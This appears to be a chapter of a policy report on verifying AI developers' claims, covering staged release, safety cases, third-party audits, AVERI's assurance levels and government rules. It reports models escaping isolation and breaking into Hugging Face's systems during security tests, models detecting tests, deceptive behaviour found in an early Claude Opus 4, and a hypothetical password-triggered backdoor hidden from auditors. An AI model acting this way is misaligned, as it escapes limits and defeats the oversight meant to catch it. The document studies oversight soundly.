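Staged release does not always prevent this outcome. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. Its author, Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2, still saw a use for staged release but concluded that developers had to guard against leaks and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

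Chinese developers now publish the best open-weight models. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has argued that openness helps China stay close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. If a similar open model appears seven months after a hosted one, keeping the hosted model closed gives defenders about as much time as they had with GPT-2. The capabilities at stake are far greater, though, and the time is more valuable because AI can now help defenders repair software.

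Many American companies have adopted these models. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an investigation, described in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as developers of such models, and raised concerns that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of other models through unauthorised *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Brundage and colleagues had identified this weakness of central access eight years earlier.

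The chairs first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. In that letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledge that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise.

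In a November 2026 report, the House chairs called US companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they wanted more American open models. The chairs were worried about dependence on a rival state's models, whereas OpenAI's GPT-2 decision was based on fear of what people would do with a published model. More American open models would reduce that dependence but would also give attackers more models that no company can monitor.

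The US government has also started to intervene in releases. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as a licensing system in practice. The 2018 report mostly envisioned researchers making such decisions themselves, and it advised governments to treat export controls with caution.

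### Protection for whistleblowers

When a developer keeps its models and methods private, its employees may be the only people who know about a danger. Brundage and colleagues only asked how well legal protections for whistleblowers had worked in other fields and whether they could help prevent misuse of AI. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary protections were inadequate because they mainly covered illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Lawmakers have since filled part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act (2024) extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to breaches of the act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic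 danger or a violation of the act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Neither law mainly concerns outside attackers, and an employee in California who reports a lesser danger, such as a product that is unusually useful for fraud, may still have to rely on general employment law.

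## What the 2020 report means by a verifiable claim

The 2020 Verifiable Claims Report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. The statement has to be precise enough that someone could show it to be false, but it doesn't have to be provable. When a company keeps a model on its own computers, outsiders mostly have to take its word for how the model behaves and what happens to their data. The mechanisms in the report are meant to give them better evidence.

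Computer scientists often use "verification" more strictly. *Formal verification* is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, under stated assumptions. Engineers have used it for decades on safety-critical software, but it is much harder to apply to machine learning. An engineer can specify mathematically that a braking program must respond within a tenth of a second, but nobody knows how to write such a specification for recognising pedestrians. Most real models were also too large for the methods available in 2020. Researchers could sometimes prove that small changes to a particular picture would not change a model's answer, but this revealed little about how the model would handle other pictures.

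Formal methods were more useful for the ordinary code around a model. Researchers who analysed YOLO, a common open-source vision program, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. But most claims people care about need other kinds of evidence.

### From a promise to a claim

The promise "We respect your privacy" is hard to refute. A company could read its customers' documents and still say it respected their privacy as it understands the word. To make the promise checkable, the company has to say whose data it means, what it will do with the data, and by when. "We delete every document within 60 seconds of returning the translation" is a verifiable claim, because one document still on a server after that time would show it to be false.

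A precise claim can still mislead people who don't know the technical terms. *Differential privacy* adds statistical noise to results so that it is hard to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that non-experts may expect more protection than this. For example, if a study finds that smokers get more cancer, an insurer can still learn something about every smoker, including those who took no part in the study.

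### Claims, arguments and evidence

Brundage and colleagues borrowed a method called *claims, arguments and evidence* (CAE) from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. Engineers use it to write an *assurance case*, a documented justification of one main claim, such as that a power plant is safe. They usually divide the main claim into sub-claims and support each with evidence from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Anything they assert without justification is called an assumption.

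People can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Passing 1,000 tests is good evidence that a system is safe only if the tests resemble real use, and somebody has to argue that they do. Regulators often require an assurance case before they grant a certificate, and an independent party normally challenges the case because the company that wrote it wants approval.

### A worked example

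Brundage and colleagues asked how a user could check the privacy claims of a service that translates sensitive documents, but they did not work through an answer. Suppose the company says, "This translation service does not keep users' text." The first step is to make the claim more exact by specifying that, 60 seconds after the user receives a translation, neither the company nor its suppliers hold the text or anything from which someone could reconstruct it. The next step is to divide the claim into sub-claims.

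| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program deletes the text | Outside experts read the code and run test documents through it | The experts would notice hidden copying | A test document in a log file |
| The servers run that program and no other | The chips send signed reports of what they are running | Nobody has broken the chips' protection | A report that does not match the published program |
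| No other system keeps a copy | An auditor searches backups, crash reports and suppliers' computers | The company has disclosed every system | A user's text in a crash report |
| The company does not train models on the text | An auditor reads training records and tries to make later models repeat planted sentences | The records are complete | A later model that completes a planted random sentence |

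The argument is that text can survive only in the translation program, in a program secretly substituted for it, in some other system or in a trained model. If that list is complete and all four sub-claims are true, the main claim follows. But the list may be incomplete, since text could also survive in, for example, an employee's photograph of a screen.

The signed reports in the second row use *remote attestation*. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a measurement of the software it is running, and an outsider can compare that measurement with one of the published version. Google's Project Oak, which the 2020 report describes, combined this with secure enclaves. An enclave would pass data to another only after confirming that the other would apply the same rules. But such a system enforces whatever rules people give it, so if the rules let the company keep text for a year, the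 system would allow it. Researchers have also found ways to defeat some secure enclaves.

The tests can also miss rare failures. If an auditor plants 1,000 documents at random and later finds none of them, they can be about 95% confident that the service keeps fewer than 0.3% of documents, provided that the search would have found any copies. But if the service keeps one document in 10,000, perhaps because of a rare crash, the same test would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Few users could do any of this themselves, so most would have to rely on someone with the necessary skills and access.

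### The ten mechanisms

Each mechanism in the 2020 report deals with an obstacle to checking claims.

| Type | Mechanism | Problem | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits | Outsiders cannot see enough to check a developer's claims | A coalition of interested groups |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers overlook risks that attackers could exploit | Organisations developing AI |
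| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive, and no formal process, to report faults | AI developers |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | A developer that reveals its failures bears the cost alone | AI developers |
| Software | Audit trails | Developers lack traceable records of how they built and ran a system | Standards bodies, with academia and industry |
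| Software | Interpretability research | People cannot see why a model gives its answers | Organisations developing AI, and funders |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Common standards are missing and few developers have the skills | AI developers |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Specialised AI chips lack the secure enclaves found on ordinary chips | Industry and academia |
| Hardware | Precise compute measurement | Developers have no standard way to report the computing power they use | One or more AI laboratories |
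| Hardware | Compute for academics | Academics cannot afford to test claims about large systems | Government funders |

Several of these mechanisms would help with the translation service. Secure hardware supports the second sub-claim, an auditor could investigate the third, and a bounty would reward an outsider who found text that the company should have deleted. The mechanisms also let customers and campaigners ask a company for specific steps, such as publishing its code and allowing an audit, instead of asking it to take privacy seriously.

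### Checking on rivals

Companies also need evidence about each other, to be sure that testing carefully will not put them behind their competitors. How much this evidence matters depends on their incentives. The numbers below illustrate what each outcome might be worth to one company.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests carefully | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 2 | 1 |

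If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, careful testing is worth 3*p* on average and cutting corners is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Careful testing is better when *p* is above 50%, so an auditor's report that raised *p* from 40% to 90% would change the company's decision.

But suppose that cutting corners while the rival is careful is worth 4 instead of 2. Cutting corners is then worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from being careful, so even perfect evidence of the rival's good behaviour would not be enough to make the company careful. The company would also need to fear a penalty or retaliation.

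OpenAI has recently said that it faces this problem. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls for collective action by the leading laboratories and for governments to make monitoring and coordination easier. In a later post, OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass. Until someone settles those details, rivals cannot check whether a company has complied.

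OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety. Competitors would probably need something like detailed compute records to confirm such a pause.

### Arms control and antitrust law

States have a similar problem with weapons. If one state breaks a treaty, the others can impose sanctions or build the weapon too, but first they have to find out. Brundage and colleagues listed four conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed:

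- A clear line separates banned weapons from permitted ones.
- The weapon seems more horrible than useful.
- States can check that others are complying.
- The agreement needs only a few states.

They counted the agreements on blinding lasers and landmines among the successes. The ban on chemical weapons has been less successful, since Syria's government used them against civilians. Earlier rules on submarines and poison gas failed in wartime, although states had wanted restraint.

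Military AI meets few of these conditions. Many states can obtain it, much of the software has civilian uses, and a drone that selects its own targets may look just like one that a person controls. Brundage and colleagues thought that a general ban was unlikely to succeed but that states might agree to prohibit particular uses. They suggested exploring ways to monitor hardware, though they expected major practical difficulties. Inspectors can count and track chips, and each chip has a known maximum number of operations per second, but anyone can easily copy code and models.

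Companies that cooperate face a different problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. American courts usually ask whether an agreement harms consumers, but they condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They do not accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe.

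Antitrust law allows competitors to work together in ways that help consumers, for example by sharing know-how. AI companies could therefore probably develop a common safety test without much legal risk, as long as they kept their commercial plans to themselves. A private agreement to delay their next models would be much riskier, since it would restrict what customers could buy. Brundage and colleagues also warned companies not to use verification as cover for practices that harm consumers.

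### Three limits

In their conclusion, Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons why verifiable claims would not be enough. The first is that narrow claims are easier to verify, but general claims usually matter more to society. The translation service might delete every document on time and still mistranslate a doctor's instructions. A company that can prove the narrow claim may also be tempted to advertise it as proof that the service is safe. Dividing a large claim into smaller ones helps only if somebody can show that the smaller ones together establish the large one.

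People may also fail to check claims even when they could. Consumers who say they value privacy often choose a convenient product anyway, and Brundage and colleagues did not think consumers should bear the burden of checking. Governments can take on some of that burden, but a law does not guarantee that anyone will do the checking. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its frontier AI law will matter for AI governance well beyond the state. The title is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote about arms control, and the 2020 report quotes it too.

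The last limit is that a developer might not correct a false claim, especially if the people harmed have little power. California's law partly addresses this by forbidding large developers to make materially false statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for the biggest companies, although a public finding against one of them might cost it more.

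Outside critics object to relying on the companies at all. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute told Politico in September 2026 that industry self-regulation would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety". According to the institute, his colleague Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2020 report, told The Intercept that self-reporting was a conflict of interest. The 2020 report agrees with much of this, since it calls for independent auditors and treats regulation as necessary. But its approach is weaker on who chooses the claims, because a company could support every claim it made with excellent evidence and never mention the danger that worried people most. Auditors could ask about that danger if they worked to an independent standard.

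### Safety cases for advanced models

Since 2024, AI researchers have applied the same method to the most capable models, using the older term *safety case*. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

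Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- **Inability:** the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the system might be capable of it, but safeguards would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

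Inability is the simplest argument, but it stops working as models improve. Deference is meant for systems much more powerful than those of 2024, and someone would still have to establish that the advisers themselves are reliable.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that both companies and regulators could use safety cases. David Krueger, a co-author of Clymer's paper, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of Buhl's, had also co-written the 2020 report. But both papers justify the method by its record in other industries, so people might well have applied it to AI without the 2020 report.

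The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Most early safety cases were only sketches. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* collected the opinions of researchers, who disagreed about whether safety cases would make AI much safer.

By 2026 companies were using parts of the method on their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The chapter makes eight numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which has the same role as the assumption in the translation example that the list was complete.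 Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague outside the training team would write a dissenting report, and each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. The dissenting report is a useful challenge, but its author would still work for OpenAI.

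Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Engineers base the case for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its design as well as on test results, and they keep the case up to date until the aircraft is retired. Most AI safety cases, by contrast, start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply during training.

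Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that presented evidence and claimed a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gave no argument connecting the two. If a model fails 100 hacking tests, its developer still has to explain why it would fail at real attacks too. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

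Other researchers have tried to adapt the method more fully. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes examining the social setting of an AI system as well as its technology. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use, including comparative arguments that a system is no worse than some baseline. These comparative arguments depend heavily on the baseline, since a system can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

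### Heidy Khlaaf's criticism

Khlaaf has a more basic objection. In 2020 she worked for Adelard, which had helped develop CAE, and she is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) still accept CAE as a tool for general reasoning, but they deny that using it is enough to make a document a safety case. A safety case has to show that a system meets a risk threshold, and they argue that society should set that threshold through democratic deliberation.

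They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have taken over both jobs. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target already set.

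They also object that companies' claims are too vague to verify. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" gives no probability and does not define a catastrophe. In other industries, engineers sort safety functions into levels by how often they fail. At the strictest level, a function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A developer would need about 30,000 consecutive successful tests to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that its emergency shutdown met this standard. The tests would also have to resemble real emergencies.

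The demand for numbers is reasonable for a shutdown switch but harder to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened. Any estimate would rest largely on judgement, and a precise figure could make it look better founded than it was. But two reviewers might both accept a verbal estimate such as "very unlikely" when one means one chance in 20 and the other means one in 10,000. Even a rough numerical range would expose that disagreement and let legislators debate whether the risk was acceptable.

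Khlaaf and Myers West were less persuasive when they treated the danger of models acting autonomously as speculative. OpenAI has acknowledged that during security tests in 2026, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Khlaaf responded in a Bloomberg article, listed by the AI Now Institute, that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the models well before they reached Hugging Face's data. If she is right, the danger was real, but OpenAI could have contained it with existing methods.

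## Third-party auditing of AI developers

A company that writes a safety case usually also supplies most of the evidence for it. The first recommendation in the 2020 Verifiable Claims Report concerned how to have third parties check that evidence.

### The 2020 proposal

A developer's own account of its safety work is weak evidence even if everyone at the company is honest. Its staff choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and their employer wants to release the product. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because the company holds the records that would reveal a problem. Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons to keep some information, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help attackers, private. But a company can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

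A third-party auditor can examine an AI developer's confidential records under secure conditions. The public still can't see those records, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the auditor sees enough to find out the truth and would lose more by issuing a false report than by issuing one the developer dislikes.

Brundage and colleagues described four forms that auditing could take:

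- An independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them.
- Several government agencies carry out the whole process.
- A private expert organisation, or a group of them, does the auditing.
- The company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The report's definition of third-party auditing excludes self-auditing, though self-auditing may be the easiest form of auditing to start with. A body with legal powers can impose a penalty after a bad finding, but a private auditor can usually only publish the finding, and only if its contract allows it.

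Brundage and colleagues named the audited companies, the industry's largest firms and taxpayers as possible funders of audits, but did not choose between them. They hoped that concern for their reputation would keep auditors honest, as it is supposed to in accounting, where companies prefer to hire auditors that investors trust. They also considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field.

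One way to fund audits and connect them to the law was a *regulatory market*, an idea that two of the report's co-authors, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, had developed earlier. The government sets the outcome it wants, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the checks. For example, a government could decide that a medical chatbot may give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000. Each chatbot company would have to hire a licensed private regulator, which would decide how to test for this. The government would then check the regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients kept missing the target.

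A regulatory market spares officials from writing technical rules that would soon be out of date, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies faced similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many top-rated securities later failed. The scheme therefore depends on the government being able to measure outcomes itself. It can measure bad medical advice by sampling conversations, but the risk of a rare catastrophe would be much harder to measure because an industry could take large risks for years before anything went wrong.

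The 2020 report recommended only a task force, which could have decided which applications to audit first, how to protect intellectual property and how much to standardise the process.

### The tradition of algorithmic audits

Other researchers were already auditing AI systems, often without asking the companies. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

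Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released improved versions, which lowered error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 23% for these women. The difference suggests that public criticism had an effect, although this was not a randomized experiment.

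Raji also wrote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) with Andrew Smart and other colleagues, mostly at Google. It describes an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Internal auditors have full access and can intervene before release, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could examine only products already on sale. But an employer can overrule its internal auditors or withhold their findings. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three co-authors argued that outside auditors needed institutions to support them, including a board to oversee their work.

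*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, drew on a survey of 152 people in or near the field of algorithmic auditing and interviews with ten of its leaders. The paper recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a way to evaluate or accredit auditors. It also recommended that auditors involve the people most likely to be harmed.

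This last recommendation addresses the 2020 report's weakness concerning who chooses the claims to be verified. The *Gender Shades* audit mattered whether or not the three companies it covered had promised equal accuracy. Researchers in this tradition started with a harm, then looked for the systems that caused it.

### An audit step by step

Suppose a company says it releases a model only after tests show that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and it hires an auditor to check that claim.

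The auditor and the company first agree on the scope of the audit. If the contract covers only the public chatbot, the auditor may truthfully report that it passed even though a more capable model inside the company has not been tested. Suppose the company runs 20 systems and one of them is dangerous. An auditor who examines four at random will miss the dangerous one 80% of the time, and an auditor who lets the company choose the four may never see it. The company may also give the chatbot new tools a week after the audit, and the report would then describe a version that is no longer in use.

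*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, distinguishes several kinds of access an auditor can have. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send requests to the model and read its answers. *White-box* access includes the model's weights and internal activity. *Outside-the-box* access provides information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

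Black-box tests are poor at finding behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Suppose a model attacks other computers whenever it reads a secret password of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so an auditor testing a million a day would need more than 500 years to try them all. An auditor with the model's weights can do better than guess, by calculating which changes to an input make bad behaviour more likely, but might still not find the password.

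Auditors with only black-box access also can't test what a model could do after someone modified it. A model may refuse to write malicious code because of its safety training, but someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing. An auditor who can retrain the model in the same way can find out what it is capable of without the refusals. Auditors can only learn from documents whether the company's engineers saw a worrying result and left it out of a report.

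Companies worry that giving auditors this much access could leak their model weights. Casper and co-authors thought auditors could work through restricted connections or on the company's premises, as financial auditors often do. These arrangements protect the weights but give the company more control over how the auditor works.

The auditor then tests the model, but there are few agreed standards for these tests. One tester may spend two days on simple requests and conclude that the model is poor at hacking. Another may spend a month, give the model better tools and conclude that it is good at hacking. If neither has broken any rule, the company can rehire the first tester the next year to get the more favorable result.

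The company may also prepare its model for the tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI model, however, may detect a test even if nobody at the company meant it to.

Who pays an auditor can affect what it reports. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Both firms collapsed soon afterwards, so concern for its reputation did not keep Andersen honest.

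Better evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and co-authors published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment method alone.

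Auditors in other industries are often expected to earn no more than 10 or 15% of their fees from any one client. An auditor that specialised in leading AI companies would struggle to meet that standard. It would need seven clients of equal size to get below 15% and 11 to get below 10%, and there may not be that many leading companies.

What an auditor can publish often depends on its contract, which may give the company a say. Readers can also misunderstand an accurate report. An auditor may write only that it "found no evidence in three weeks that the model can carry out a serious attack", but the company's marketing department may then describe the model as "independently tested and safe".

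Even a legal duty to publish audits may achieve little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law.

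The last step is the *remedy*. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice when it released the finished model and said it had largely fixed the problem. The audit worked as it should, but Anthropic was free to ignore the advice. Where no regulator, insurer or customer acts on a bad finding, the remedy depends on the company's conscience or its fear of embarrassment.

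### Outside evaluators in practice

METR, a non-profit in California, is the best-known private evaluator of advanced models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2020 report. METR began as a project at another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and in early 2023 it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model probably could not, but the testers were unable to train the model further and did not have the final version that OpenAI released.

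Governments have also set up institutes for this work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and reported weaknesses that developers then fixed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new American agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers can bring classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that private groups lack. But these agreements are voluntary, and neither institute can stop a release, so this testing differs from the first form of audit in the 2020 report, in which auditors can punish developers.

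Most of this is model testing and falls short of a full audit, which would also examine whether managers followed their own rules, how well the company protects its model weights, and what happens to models it uses only internally. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer and usually tested a model only once. They also needed the company's permission to test again.

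METR has since done work closer to an investigation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during security tests in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to examine what had happened, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2018 report, cited METR's findings as one of two reasons the whole industry should slow down. The 2020 report had predicted that evidence about one developer would be useful to its rivals. Amodei's use of the findings is a good example, although they were evidence of a failure rather than of good behaviour.

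### AVERI and its assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a lead author of the 2020 report, left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly on 15 January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank trying to make third-party auditing of leading AI companies "effective and universal". He told Fortune (2026) that AI companies should not grade their own homework. AVERI's work is close to what the 2020 report recommended for a task force.

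AVERI's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so a company could receive a very bad report at the highest level.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps in paperwork | Undisclosed systems; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
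| 2: moderate | Months | Extensive records, including computing use, and interviews with staff | Careless work; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | The models' inner workings and all relevant company activity | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
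| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus unannounced inspections and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company or state | Entirely new methods of cheating; sabotaged chips | Several million dollars a year |

AVERI recommends level 1, the lowest level of audit, for every leading AI developer, and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models as one of the earliest level 1 audits. In January 2026, it considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, because level 4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China.

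The scale requires auditors to state what they have taken on trust, which should make it harder for a company to present three weeks of testing as a thorough inspection. But the two levels available soon assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving anyone, so a company with something serious to hide could pass both. AVERI acknowledges that auditors in some other fields would not call a level 1 engagement an audit.

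To keep audits independent, AVERI also proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that their pay not depend on the result. It says that if the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. AVERI wants an alternative to companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and suggested that the field make progress on one by the end of 2026. It also recommends an oversight body modelled on the one Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of American public companies.

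The Decoder reported that the institute had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". These donors may want their employers to face more scrutiny, but an institute that designs rules for auditors' independence can expect questions about its own. Brundage also hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits if governments do not. That could work for ordinary commercial risks, but an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe so large that it could never pay the claims.

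### What governments require

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring outside assessment. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose risks on a large scale. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A public call open for 20 working days counts as a sufficient search. This second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but a company might also qualify for it by offering terms too unattractive to draw any applicants.

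Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding and allows the European Commission to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is probably the closest arrangement now in force to the independent, government-backed body that the 2020 report described.

American state laws require less. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the weaknesses of both laws in April 2026.

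Semafor reported that federal officials met the June 2026 executive order's 1 August deadline for finishing the voluntary framework for examining models before release, but would not say whether they would publish it. They presented it to Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a few days later. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reported that the framework includes a classified threshold. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

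Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of dangerous abilities would be useful to attackers. But an examination under secret rules can reassure only the officials who carry it out. A customer or rival company who hears that a model was examined does not know what tests the model had to pass, or whether it could have failed.

A broader agreement followed on 29 September 2026, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more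 critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." External audits go beyond self-policing, but a company that dislikes its auditor's report can leave the accord as long as it is voluntary.

### Amodei's proposals

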